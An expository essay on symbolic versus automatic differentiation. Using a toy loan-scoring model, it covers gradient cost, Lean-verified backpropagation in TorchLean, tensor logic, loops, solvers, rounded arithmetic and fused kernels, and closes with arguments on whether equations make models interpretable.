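Laue also denies that loops and branches are an obstacle to symbolic differentiation. A running program leaves a trace of the operations it performed, which contains no loops or branches, and either technique can work from the trace. That is enough for training, because the software can record a new trace whenever it needs one, but not for someone who wants to read the whole model. If the bank's code used a separate formula for applicants with no credit history, the trace for any other applicant would omit that formula, and so would a derivative computed from that trace.

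### Many parameters, one loss

Laue's proof covers only forward mode, which is too slow to train large models. Each pass gives the derivative with respect to one parameter, so every training step would take 21 passes for the loan network and a billion passes for a model with a billion parameters.

The classic example of a gradient much longer than its function is Speelpenning's product, f = x₁x₂⋯xₙ, named after Bert Speelpenning, whose 1980 doctoral thesis was on fast derivatives. The derivative with respect to each input is the product of all the other inputs. The written-out gradient therefore has n² − n terms, while the function has only n (Burlachenko and Richtárik, 2025, *BurTorch*). With a thousand inputs, computing the function takes 999 multiplications, but computing the thousand derivatives separately takes 998,000.

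Most of that work is repetition, which reverse mode avoids by starting at the output. For each value vⱼ it computes an adjoint, v̄ⱼ, the derivative of the final output with respect to vⱼ:

v̄ⱼ = Σᵢ v̄ᵢ (∂vᵢ/∂vⱼ)

Here the sum runs over the values vᵢ that use vⱼ directly, and the output's own adjoint is 1. With four inputs, the program computes a = x₁x₂, then b = ax₃, then f = bx₄. The backward pass undoes these steps in turn:

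b̄ = x₄, x̄₄ = b

ā = b̄x₃, x̄₃ = b̄a

x̄₁ = āx₂, x̄₂ = āx₁

Each multiplication in the function leads to at most two in the backward pass, so a product of a thousand inputs needs about 2,000 extra multiplications instead of 998,000. Laue agrees that the product shows why reverse mode is better when there are many inputs and one output, but he does not think it shows that symbolic differentiation is any worse than forward mode.

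Training is that case, with the parameters as the inputs and the loss as the output. If the applicant to whom the regression gave a probability of 0.31 repaid, her loss is −ln p. The backward pass first computes p̄ = −1/p = −3.23 and then z̄ = p̄ · p(1 − p) = −0.69. It then multiplies z̄ by each of her inputs, which gives derivatives of −2.76 for the income coefficient, −0.34 for the debt coefficient and −0.69 for the missed-payments coefficient. The derivative for the constant term is also −0.69, so a single pass produces all four derivatives.

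### What a gradient costs

If a program computes one number in T elementary operations, reverse-mode automatic differentiation computes that number and its entire gradient in at most C · T operations. The constant C depends on which elementary operations the program may use, but not on the function or the number of inputs. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, credits this theorem to Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky.

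The proof is short. Every elementary operation takes only a few arguments, so the number of links in the graph is at most a fixed multiple of T. The backward pass crosses each link once, doing a fixed amount of work per link. This requires each operation's derivative to take little computation once the program has the operation's value. The logistic function σ meets this requirement because its derivative is σ(1 − σ). The requirement is not met when the program calls an outside simulation package, because the software then has no graph to work back through.

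Estimates of the constant vary. Baydin and colleagues put it below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while Burlachenko and Richtárik give 3 to 4. Baur and Strassen proved a bound with the constant 3 in 1983, but *How to Look Inside the Black Box* cautions against comparing it with the others, because Baur and Strassen counted only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. Measured ratios are similar. Baydin and colleagues timed a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid with up to 50 variables. With all 50, reverse mode took 1.96 times as long as the formula and forward mode took 7.69 times as long. Finite differences, which estimate each derivative by slightly changing one input at a time, took 28.63 times as long. The ratio for reverse mode was 2.16 with eight variables, so it did not rise with the number of variables.

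Reverse mode gains its speed by using more memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, and in the worst case the software has to store all T of them. Checkpointing reduces the memory needed by storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) explains that this record-keeping is also one reason a reverse pass takes more computation than a forward pass.

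Many networks also contain functions with a kink, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has no derivative at zero. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extends the bound on the computation needed for a gradient to such programs, using a generalised notion of the gradient. Sharing repeated subexpressions can also affect whether the result is correct at a kink. For example, |t| − |t| is always zero, so its slope is also zero. But at t = 0, any slope from −1 to 1 is defensible for |t|, and software that treats the two copies separately could use 1 for the first and −1 for the second, giving a total slope of 2. If the graph stores |t| once, the two contributions cancel whichever slope the software uses.

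### What remains of the disagreement

Laue agrees with Baydin and colleagues about the operations involved but disagrees about whether the form of the result makes automatic differentiation a separate technique. In a section headed "AD Is Not Symbolic Differentiation", Baydin and colleagues distinguish automatic differentiation, which returns numbers, from symbolic differentiation, which returns expressions. But they also describe forward mode, in its simplest form, as symbolic differentiation of each elementary operation, with the numerical results kept along the way.

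Others take a position in between. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025), a physics paper that needed derivatives to calculate the energy density around a hypothetical warp drive, calls automatic differentiation "just a restricted, disciplined form of structured symbolic differentiation". Automatic differentiation has ready-made tools, whereas setting up the sharing of repeated subexpressions by hand invites mistakes. Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations*, agree that forward mode amounts to symbolic differentiation with one particular choice of shared subexpressions, but note that a symbolic system can make other choices. If a model has many outputs and most of them depend on only a few inputs, the table of its derivatives is mostly zeros. A symbolic system can compute single entries of that table,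 while forward mode computes whole columns and reverse mode whole rows.

Reverse mode can also produce expressions. *Denotationally Correct, Purely Functional, Efficient Reverse-mode Automatic Differentiation* (2022) presents it as a transformation that turns a program into another that computes its gradient. The new program needs at most 4 · 3ᵖ times as much computation as the original, where p measures how deeply the original nests array operations. For a fixed level of nesting, this factor is again constant, whatever the number of inputs. The scale of machine learning therefore doesn't in principle prevent gradients from being written symbolically, as long as a program with named intermediate results counts as symbolic. It is much less certain that such a program would explain anything to its reader.

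### What a derivative can tell a reader

The loan regression shows a derivative at its most readable. The effect of missed payments on the probability of repayment is

∂p/∂x₃ = −0.8 p(1 − p)

which is the coefficient times p(1 − p). For the applicant at 0.31, it means that missed payments lower her probability at a rate of about 17 percentage points each. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the rate cannot exceed 20 points for anyone. The formula for income is the same with 0.5 in place of −0.8, so at a given debt ratio one missed payment always cancels out $16,000 of income. A loan officer could work all this out without running the model.

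Derivatives of the loss can be informative too. Baydin and colleagues acknowledge that symbolic derivatives sometimes give valuable insight into a problem's structure. The derivative with respect to the regression's constant term is p − y for each borrower, and these derivatives sum to zero at the best fit. The fitted probabilities for past borrowers therefore add up to the number who repaid.

For the small network, the effect of missed payments is

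∂p/∂x₃ = −p(1 − p)[0.92h₁(1 − h₁) + 1.33h₂(1 − h₂) + 1.92h₃(1 − h₃) + 1.87h₄(1 − h₄)]

This is harder to read but still useful. Every hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so every term in the brackets is positive, and a missed payment can never help an applicant. Test cases alone could not prove this, however many were run. The size of the effect still has to be calculated for each applicant. The bracket comes to 1.46 for the applicant above and 0.78 for someone with twice her income and the same debt ratio.

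The corresponding bracket for the debt ratio has mixed signs:

−3.45h₁(1 − h₁) − 3.99h₂(1 − h₂) + 0.96h₃(1 − h₃) + 1.02h₄(1 − h₄)

An auditor who noticed the two positive terms might look for applicants whose scores rise when they take on debt, and would find some. An applicant with an income of $150,000, two missed payments and no debts scores 1.776. If she borrows a fifth of her income, her score rises to 1.798. The effect is tiny, but a bank would want to know about it, and the formula helps an auditor find such cases.

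This kind of reading requires few terms. Sapienza and colleagues give a general formula in which a derivative is a sum over every path through the graph from the input to the output, and each path contributes the product of the derivatives along it. The loan network has four paths from missed payments to the output, one through each hidden unit, which are the four terms in the brackets. A network with three inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 units would have only about 90,000 connections, but 10²⁰ paths from each input. Forward and reverse mode still take little computation because they add paths together wherever they meet, but the separate routes by which an input affects the output are then no longer visible.

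The software instead keeps a long list of short steps, each of which refers to earlier ones. This is much like what *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) calls a program, a composition of elementary operations that forms a computation graph. To understand one step, a reader has to trace its inputs back through the others, as a programmer does with unfamiliar code.

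Naming the shared parts can make the tracing easier if the names stand for something meaningful. *Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation Using Symbolic Differential Algebra* (2025) recommends assigning a new symbol to any complicated, recurring expression. For the function 1/r, where r is the distance from the origin, the derivative in the x direction is then −x/r³, which is quicker to compute and easier to read than −x/(x² + y² + z²)^(3/2). The symbol h₂ also saves computation, but while a physicist can understand r as a distance, a loan officer who looks up h₂ will find only another weighted mixture of income, debt and missed payments.

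## What symbolic systems need in order to train current models

The loan network contains only additions, multiplications and one smooth curve, so software can differentiate it easily. A language model or an image generator also involves tables of words, sequences of varying length, random noise and code written for particular chips. Developers often train such models on rewards from programs that have no formula. A symbolic system would have to handle all of this to replace PyTorch. Existing systems handle much of it, but for several operations the equation contains only a name, and ordinary code does the computation.

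### One graph to run, differentiate and check

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the broadest attempts, a system built in Lean. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. People write mathematical proofs in it, and a small trusted program checks every step. Developers who want to prove something about a network usually train it in PyTorch, export a copy to an exchange format and give that copy to a separate verifier. The proof then applies to the copy, which may differ from the original in how it pads an image, for example, or may lack a branch that did not run during the export.

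TorchLean avoids the copy by using a single computational graph to run the model, compute its gradients and prove facts about it. The user writes the model in a style close to PyTorch's, and the software turns it into this graph, which also records the shape of every result. The graph accepts exact real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals as inputs.

Intervals make the proofs possible. Suppose the bank knows only that its applicant earns between $39,000 and $41,000. Feeding the interval from 3.9 to 4.1 through the regression gives a score between −0.85 and −0.75, which proves that the bank would refuse her at any income in that range. George and colleagues did the same with a simple classifier of handwritten digits. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and for 318 of them Lean confirmed that changing each pixel value by up to 0.02 could not alter the label. Larger networks are harder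 to verify. On 30 problems from a standard verification benchmark, plain intervals settled none and a tighter method settled 6. An outside program found bounds good enough for 13, but these count as proved only after Lean has replayed them. Such a proof shows that a refusal is stable but does not explain why the model refused.

The central theorem concerns backpropagation. For a graph G with inputs x, which include the parameters, it states that

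backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ s

where DG(x) is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, the raised T swaps its rows and columns, and s gives a weight to each output. A loss is a single output with weight 1, so in training the right-hand side is simply the gradient. The theorem has three conditions. All the shapes in the graph must fit together, the numbers must be exact real numbers, and every operation in the graph must come with a derivative rule that someone has proved correct.

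The proof first shows that carrying a small change forward through the graph and carrying the weights backward are two ways to compute the same number:

(DG(x) δ) · s = δ · (DG(x)ᵀ s)

Here δ is the small change in the inputs. The proof then uses the calculus of each operation and extends the result one node at a time. Someone who adds a new operation therefore has to prove only one fact about it for the theorem to cover every graph that uses it.

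George and colleagues have proved the derivative rules for matrix multiplication, convolution, softmax (which turns scores into probabilities), the usual loss functions and basic attention, in which a transformer weighs the words of a text against one another. They do not yet claim a derivative proof for a complete GPT-style model, or for the masked blocks that prevent such a model from using later words. Their proof that the graph computes the same thing as the user's program covers only a restricted class of programs.

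The system can run much more than it can prove. What it can run includes image classifiers, small GPT-style language models, Mamba (a recurrent alternative to the transformer), diffusion models for generating images, networks for physics equations and agents that learn from rewards. George and colleagues offer these examples as evidence that the system can handle these kinds of training, and do not claim competitive results.

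Shahin (2026), in *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean*, takes a different route to correct derivatives. His tool returns a formula for the derivative of one particular function, a condition under which the formula holds, and a proof. For log(3/x) it returns

(0·x − 3·1) / x² / (3/x), provided that x ≠ 0 and 3/x ≠ 0

which is −1/x before anyone has tidied it up. Shahin tested the tool on 500 random functions with up to 67 nodes each. It differentiated all of them, with a median time of 0.18 seconds and a maximum of 1.9.

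The stated condition could be the most useful part for a bank. Lean's mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so a loan model written there would give an applicant with large debts and no income a debt ratio of 0, the best possible value. The condition "income ≠ 0" would flag this case. Such conditions can also be stricter than necessary. For one of the 500 functions, no value of x satisfied the condition, so the proof was correct but useless. Shahin's tool handles only functions of one variable, so it cannot train even the regression, which has four parameters. He leaves several variables, conditionals and rounded arithmetic for later.

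### Arrays with indices and sums

A current model works on arrays, so a symbolic system has to treat an array as a single object. For the hidden layer of the loan network, that takes one equation for all applicants:

H[n,j] = σ(A[j,i] X[n,i] + c[j])

Here n numbers the applicants, j the hidden units and i the inputs. In Domingos's tensor logic, software sums over any index that is missing on the left, in this case i. The equation stays the same for a million applicants and a thousand hidden units. Attention takes two lines:

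Comp[p,p′] = softmax(Query[p,d] Key[p′,d] / √D)

Attn[p,d] = Comp[p,p′] Val[p′,d]

The indices p and p′ are positions in a text, and Comp holds the weight that the word at p gives to the word at p′.

Software can differentiate such expressions without breaking them into single numbers. A fast earlier algorithm for higher derivatives relied on a notation that PyTorch and similar libraries do not use. Laue (2020), in *A Simple and Efficient Tensor Calculus for Machine Learning*, gives an equally efficient method for the simpler index notation these libraries use, and offers it as an online calculator.

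The mathematics of arrays is therefore well developed, but the software is less mature. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) reports tests of Domingos's language on logical rules and on predicting missing facts in a database. On the second task the system scored 0.31, where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. It scored 0.33 on questions that required combining facts, after the experimenters removed the direct links from the training data. These results support the connection between rules and arrays, but the tests did not include a transformer.

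Packages that write out a network's formula in full are even more limited. JuliaGNI's *SymbolicNeuralNetworks*, a Julia library, is meant for "relatively small" networks. It derives a symbolic gradient, generates code from it, and then repairs the code by finding and replacing certain pieces of text. According to its documentation, the developers adjusted these repair functions as problems came up, and one of the errors they patch is not fully understood, so users can't verify the code just by reading the equation.

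TorchLean treats the shape of an array as part of its type, which lets it reject many mismatched array operations before the program runs. For example, a developer might mean to add a separate constant to each column of a table but add the constants along the rows instead. PyTorch may run that program without an error and train a different model from the one in the paper.

### Loops and sequences of varying length

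Imagine that the bank's model also reads an applicant's payment history, one month at a time, and keeps a running summary h:

h[t+1] = σ(a·h[t] + b·u[t] + c)

where u[t] is the payment in month t. One applicant has six months of history and another has sixty. The usual solution is to unroll the loop, which means copying the step once per month. Since every copy uses the same a, its derivative is a sum with one term per month:

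∂L/∂a = Σₜ h̄[t+1] · h[t+1](1 − h[t+1]) · h[t]

with h̄ standing, as before, for the derivative of the loss with respect to h.

Domingos writes such a loop as one equation and marks the time index with an asterisk, so the software overwrites h each month instead of keeping its old values. This saves memory when the model is only running, but the backward pass in training still needs those values.

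Unrolling requires knowing the number of steps in advance. George and colleagues accept this limit in TorchLean, whose verified graphs contain no loop or branch that depends on the data. The restriction matters less for training a transformer on existing text, whose length is known, than for running one that generates text until it outputs a stop signal.

In *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program*, Sheneman (2026) keeps loops and branches. Each model in his system is a small program stored as data. A single interpreter runs any such program, records the numerical steps it executes, and the system computes the gradient from that record. A reader can still see the whole program, including branches that a single run doesn't take.

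Speed was the main obstacle. Sheneman found that an earlier interpreter written in PyTorch spent 85 to 90% of its time wrapping values and walking through the program, and about 1% on arithmetic. His new version wraps only the numbers that need derivatives. It also fits many sets of parameters in one pass. With 256 sets, this cut the computing time per set about sixtyfold.

He designed the system for searches that try thousands of small scientific models and fit each one briefly. If a developer trains one fixed model for long enough, compiling it into its own graph is faster. In his tests, the break-even point was between 213 and about 42,000 training steps. He measured performance on ordinary processors, and the system doesn't support arrays whose shape varies during a run or programs that change stored values. It shows that readable loops are compatible with exact gradients, but given these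 limits, it is not a way to train a large language model.

### Kinks, lookups and choices

George and colleagues prove the derivative rule for ReLU everywhere except at zero, where the function has a kink. Their software follows a fixed convention at that point, as PyTorch does, but they do not claim that the result is a valid generalised gradient. They treat logarithms, division and maxima in the same way, so each proof holds as long as every logarithm has a positive argument, every denominator is nonzero and no two candidates for the maximum are tied.

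Looking something up in a table causes less trouble than it might seem to. A language model turns each word into a row of numbers from a table, and the loan model could do the same with occupations. The occupation code is a whole number, and a derivative with respect to "occupation 17" would make no sense. The numbers in row 17, however, are ordinary parameters. TorchLean passes the code through a separate channel that carries no gradients and sends the gradient to the row. In tensor logic the lookup is a product:

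E[n,d] = O[n,k] T[k,d]

where O[n,k] is 1 if applicant n has occupation k and 0 otherwise. The derivative with respect to the table T is just O, so only the rows in use receive an update.

Many large language models also contain a router, a small network that sends each word to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. An equation can express this too:

y = Σₑ Rₑ(x) gₑ(x) fₑ(x)

Here fₑ is the output of expert e, gₑ is the weight the router gives it, and Rₑ is 1 for the chosen experts and 0 for the rest. Suppose the router scores two experts at 0.51 and 0.49 and uses only the first. The gradient improves the first expert and its weight but doesn't measure how well the second would have done. A slight change in the scores could switch the router to the second expert and make the output jump, but the derivative at the current scores doesn't reflect this.

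Domingos notes that tensor logic can express conditionals by multiplying each case by its condition. But mixture-of-experts models save computation by running only a few experts for each input, and software that ran every expert and multiplied most of the results by zero would lose that saving. Domingos suggests using a database engine that would skip the zeros in mostly empty arrays, but this is still a proposal. TorchLean's list of operations with proved derivatives does not include a routing step, which selects the experts to run.

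### Random sampling

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, so their training adds random noise to each image first. With x₀ for the original value of a pixel and ε for the noise, the noisy value is

x = √α · x₀ + √(1 − α) · ε

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the image gets noisier. At α = 0.64, a pixel of 0.5 with a noise value of −1 becomes 0.8 · 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. Once the software has drawn ε, nothing in the equation is random, and the derivative with respect to x₀ is 0.8 whatever the noise was. George and colleagues therefore make the noise an explicit input. In a separate proof they show what distribution the noisy image has if ε comes from a bell curve. The random number generator remains outside the equations, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a training run would need its starting value as well.

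This works because a small change in the parameters moves the result smoothly. It fails when the random draw is a choice between separate options, as when a language model picks its next word. Raising a word's probability from 0.31 to 0.32 usually leaves the chosen word unchanged and occasionally changes it to another. No ordinary derivative describes that, so developers use reinforcement learning methods instead.

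### Solvers inside a model, and models inside a solver

Sometimes a quantity in a model is the solution of an equation. A bank might want to use the effective monthly interest rate r on a loan of $10,000 that the borrower repays in 24 payments of P dollars:

10,000 = P · [1 − (1 + r)⁻²⁴] / r

For payments of $500, a solver finds r = 1.51%. No simple formula gives r in terms of P, but the model can still be trained. If F(r, P) = 0 is the equation, then

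dr/dP = −(∂F/∂P) / (∂F/∂r)

provided that the denominator is not zero. This implies that raising the payment by $10 raises the monthly rate by about 0.17 percentage points. The software needs the equation and its solution, but not the steps by which the solver got there. For once, the equation is both easier to read and easier to differentiate than the code that solves it.

Algebraic modelling languages let engineers write whole problems in this form and, like PROSE, leave the rest to a solver. One such language, the Julia package JuMP, computes derivatives in reverse mode by default but also offers symbolic differentiation. The documentation for the symbolic option, *SymbolicAD*, gives an example that suits it, a problem with 10,000 constraints of the form sin(xᵢ) ≤ 1. The software differentiates the sine once, gets cos(xᵢ), and fills in 10,000 values. Symbolic differentiation does poorly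 when a problem has many different constraints or very long ones.

Machine learning partly fits this pattern. The regression's loss has one term for each of a million borrowers, all of the same form, so software could derive (p − y)x₃ once and fill in each borrower's data. For a deep network, the terms would still share one form, but that form would be enormous. JuMP also deliberately has few simplification rules and does not recognise that sin²x + cos²x equals 1, so its derivatives may not come out in the form a mathematician would choose.

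ModelingToolkit, another Julia system, applies this equation-based style to simulation and transforms a model's equations before solving them. In the blog post *Generalizing Automatic Differentiation to Automatic Sparsity, Uncertainty, Stability, and Parallelism*, Rackauckas (2021), one of its developers, describes differentiation as a compiler trick that turns code for a function into code for its derivative, and asks which other mathematical problems the same trick could solve. As the title suggests, software with access to a model's structure might also work out which derivatives are always zero or which parts can run in parallel. This is an engineering argument for symbolic models, separate from any demand for explainability.

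A network can also appear inside a solver's problem. Dowson, Parker and Bent (2025), in *MathOptAI.jl*, present a library that inserts trained networks into JuMP models. The bank could use it to write its letters to refused applicants, by asking for the smallest change in income and debt that brings the network's score up to 0. The library offers three ways to include the network:

- The full-space form gives every intermediate result its own variable and equation. The loan network would add ten of each.
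- The reduced-space form substitutes the equations into one another, which leaves a single long expression.
- The gray-box form keeps the network out of the algebra. The solver sends inputs to PyTorch and gets back the output and its derivatives.

Only the gray-box form can handle very large networks, because the size of the solver's problem then depends on the network's inputs and outputs, not the layers between them. It has worked with networks of hundreds of millions of parameters, and it can use a graphics processor (GPU).

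Dowson and colleagues also describe the main drawback of treating the network as a gray box. Solvers that guarantee the best solution overall need access to the equations, so they can't be used. The remaining solvers look for a solution that is at least as good as any nearby one. This weakens the explanation, because the bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a certain change would have been enough, but not that it was the smallest such change.

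### Arithmetic with rounded numbers

Equations use exact numbers, but computers round. Two formulas that are equal on paper can give different results, as with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which appears in the loss of nearly every classifier:

ln(eᵃ + eᵇ) = a + ln(1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

With a and b both equal to 100, the right-hand side gives 100.69. The left-hand side fails in 32-bit arithmetic, because e¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁴³ and the largest number the format can hold is about 3 · 10³⁸. A symbolic system therefore needs a way to choose which of two mathematically equal formulas to run. The order of operations in a sum also matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts 100,000,000 before adding 1.

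George and colleagues define 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit inside Lean and prove that each basic operation returns the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows. They do not prove that any particular chip behaves this way. The international standard for computer arithmetic also doesn't specify exactly how exponentials and logarithms should round, so two compliant machines can give different results.

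A test with a neural controller shows how slow this arithmetic is. The controller steers a physical system, and a second network computes an energy-like quantity, V. If V keeps falling from every starting point in a region, the system settles down. Training has two stages. The first proposes the controller and V, and the second looks for states where V fails to fall and adjusts the networks. George and colleagues held the results of the first stage fixed and ran a small version of the second, with networks of width 100, ten candidate states and a single search step. PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long.

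The gap comes mainly from the arithmetic, not from writing models as equations or from symbolic differentiation. PyTorch also records a graph and uses reverse mode, but it used the processor's built-in circuits for arithmetic, whereas TorchLean imitated them in software, one operation at a time, in a language designed for proofs. The figure of 1,212 seconds applies to this mode, which runs exactly the arithmetic that the proofs describe, and not to the modes in which TorchLean uses the machine's own arithmetic or a GPU.

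The test was also too small to support a general ratio. PyTorch found a positive loss, the sign of a possible failure, at nine of the ten states and TorchLean at seven, but ten states are too few to show that either searches better. In practice, developers still have to choose between proofs about the arithmetic and training at full speed.

### Memory limits and fused kernels

The two equations for attention define a table, Comp, with an entry for every pair of words. For a text of 100,000 words that is 10 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a transformer computes many such tables. Fast implementations never store the table. They go through the words in blocks and keep only three running quantities per row: the highest score so far (m), a total (l) and a weighted sum (o). When a new score s with value v arrives, they update these to

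m′ = max(m, s)

l′ = l·eᵐ⁻ᵐ′ + eˢ⁻ᵐ′

o′ = o·eᵐ⁻ᵐ′ + v·eˢ⁻ᵐ′

After the last word, o/l exactly equals the result of the two original equations. FlashAttention, the best-known version, does all this in a fused kernel, a GPU program that combines several steps without writing intermediate results to main memory.

A symbolic system could in principle find this rearrangement by itself, but in practice specialists write the kernel by hand and the system calls it. TorchLean includes a theorem that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention, but the schematic code that George and colleagues print ignores the block size and defines the fused operation as ordinary attention, so the proof takes one step. They state that the theorem proves nothing about any actual GPU program.

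Lean has no access to the kernels, the code that runs on the GPU, or to the vendor's libraries. It also has no access to the order in which thousands of parallel units add up their results, which may change between runs. For each kernel, TorchLean records which operation it should perform, on what shapes and at what precision. The developers then assume that the kernel performs that operation correctly, which they test but do not prove. Since practically all large models train on GPUs or similar chips, a proof about such a model currently depends on many of these assumptions.

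### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning a model acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what paid off. A language model might write a program and earn 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. Nobody can differentiate the tests, but the standard method does not require it. The gradient of the expected reward is

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇ ln p(action)]

so training needs the reward's value and the derivative of the model's own probability. Suppose the bank approved loans at random, with the regression's p as the probability of approval. If it approved the applicant at p = 0.31 and made $500 on her loan, her contribution to the gradient with respect to the score would be 500 · (1 − 0.31) = 345, and training would raise the scores of similar applicants. The equation contains no theory of why she repaid.

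George and colleagues define the surrounding mathematics in Lean. The return at step t, for instance, is the current reward plus a discounted share of what follows:

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

With γ = 0.9 and a single reward of 1 at the third and last step, the three returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. They also build one complete environment, a grid in which an agent loses a point per move until it reaches its goal. Because the grid's rules are part of the system, Lean can check statements about the agent and its world together. For anything larger, such as a video game, an outside simulator supplies a record of states, actions and rewards. Lean checks that the record has the right format, but it cannot check whether the simulator is accurate.

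### What a named box hides

| Requirement | How far symbolic systems meet it | What stays outside the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays | Met | Sometimes, repairs to the generated code |
| Loops | Met if the length is known, or if the software records each run | Features such as changing stored values |
| ReLU and table lookup | Met under stated conditions | The convention at a kink |
| Routing to experts | Easy to write, but without proved gradients | An efficient way to skip unused experts |
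| Random sampling | Met for smooth uses of noise | The random number generator |
| Solvers | Met where the solution satisfies a known equation | The solver's search, or a whole network in gray-box form |
| Rounded arithmetic | Met, but far too slow for training | The behaviour of the actual chip |
| Fused kernels | Only as a named black box | The GPU code |
| Reinforcement learning | Met for the update rule | The simulator or grader |

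Some of these boxes reduce transparency more than others. When a symbolic system calls a GPU kernel for attention, the equations for attention remain readable. The box hides how the chip computes them, but an auditor can compare the kernel's output with the equations on any number of inputs. She can't be certain that the kernel always follows the equations, but she loses little understanding of the system. The hidden details, such as the order in which a processor adds numbers, would interest few people who ask why they were refused a loan.

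A grader is different because its name doesn't refer to a specific equation. The update rule for reinforcement learning fits on one line, but an auditor who reads it learns only that training raised the reward, R. If R comes from another neural network that judges answers, most of what shaped the model's behaviour is in that network. Adding that network's equations would help the auditor only if she could understand them.

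The same is true of a gray box. In JuMP the bank could write its whole model as

score = N(x₁, x₂, x₃)

and leave N to PyTorch. Software can read this symbolic specification, differentiate it and pass it to a solver, yet it contains less information than the Python code it calls. A regulator that required models in symbolic form would therefore also have to specify which operations a developer may leave as names.

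## Theoretical arguments on whether an equation explains a model

Symbolic systems can already train many kinds of models, but the resulting equations may not explain anything. Most theoretical objections to treating equations as explanations are about long or complicated models, and apply in any notation. If an objection still applies after the same function is rewritten as a Python program, it isn't specific to equations.

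### Three kinds of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three properties that people conflate when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp all of it and work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training procedure behaves, for instance because they can prove that it converges to a single solution.

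The loan regression is easy to simulate. Its score takes three multiplications and three additions, and the sign of the score decides the loan. The network needs 16 multiplications and four values of the logistic function, which a person could still work out with a calculator. A regression with 5,000 inputs would take much longer than the network. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because a big enough one can be less transparent than a compact network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his categories and lists symbolic regression under simulatability because its formulas are meant to be short enough to inspect, an advantage that a Python function of the same length would share.

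The two loan models differ more sharply in decomposability. The regression's −0.8 is the effect of one missed payment, while h₂ has no meaning anyone can name. h₂ also isn't unique, because the network gives the same outputs if h₂ and h₃ swap places along with their weights, or if 1 − h₂ replaces h₂ and the weights and the constant change to match. There are 24 ways to order the four hidden units and 16 ways to choose which of them to replace like this, so at least 384 different sets of 21 numbers describe the same network.

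Linear models can be hard to interpret too, because each weight depends on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency. If the bank added "accounts in collections" as a fourth input, the −0.8 could shrink considerably, even though missed payments would be no less of a problem. Lipton also observes that linear models often match networks only when experts give them heavily engineered inputs, which may be hard to interpret.

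Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to one solution, but they have no such guarantee for modern networks. The two training methods have about equally short specifications. Linear regression trains predictably because of the shape of its loss function, and stating a network's training method in symbols would not change the shape of the network's loss function.

How well readers understand an equation in practice has to be tested by experiment. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), for example, surveyed people to test whether they could work out a formula's output and behaviour.

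### Short formulas and mechanisms

A formula can be short, and its behaviour obvious, without anyone knowing why it holds. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers lose this distinction in equation discovery, where software searches data for the laws of a physical system. The best-known method, SINDy, builds an equation from a few terms selected from a list. Rowan and Doostan tabulated the meanings of "interpretable" in 16 papers on equation discovery and symbolic regression. In all 16, the word referred to sparsity, a compact expression in familiar functions. In eight, it also meant that a reader can easily infer how the expression behaves, and in only two did it mean that the terms correspond to known mechanisms.

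In one of their thought experiments, an engineer pushes on the free end of a beam with force F, measures the displacement u, and gets this equation from her software:

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

The engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as the stiffening that occurs when a beam bends a long way, because she already knew the mechanics. If F is instead the hours a student spends studying and u is the student's test score relative to the average, the equation is just as short, but nobody can say what its terms represent. In both cases, the equation implies that u starts to fall once F exceeds λ₁/(2λ₂). The engineer dismisses this as an artefact because she knows that a harder push doesn't bend a beam less. For the student, the fall could be an artefact or the result of exhaustion, and the formula doesn't help to decide which.

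Rowan and Doostan also compare a simple expression with a complicated one. The simple one is a term in an equation that software finds for a substance carried along by a fluid. The equation's other three terms describe drift, diffusion and chemical reaction, but this one, λ₄|∂c/∂x|c, matches no physics the analyst knows. The complicated one is a formula full of nested logarithms and exponentials that gives the energy a material stores when it deforms. They consider the energy formula interpretable and the unfamiliar term not, because scientists know what stored energy is and what role it plays in mechanics. Rowan and Doostan would also consider an ordinary neural network interpretable if it replaced the energy formula.

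Rowan and Doostan's historical example is Kepler, whom equation-discovery papers often cite as a model. His law that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's semi-major axis is short and predicts very well, but Kepler did not know why it was true. In their account, the law became interpretable only about 70 years later, when Newton derived it from his mechanics and the inverse square law of gravity.

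Rowan and Doostan define a learned model as interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model derived that way. The definition does not depend on the model's length. They accept the odd consequence that the discovery of a new basic principle is never interpretable. Sparsity still helps, because derivations in physics seldom produce anything like a neural network, so scientists are more likely to eventually derive a short formula. This advantage comes from mathematical form and not just brevity. However, Rowan and Doostan doubt that it extends to purely empirical relations, and a loan model is purely empirical.

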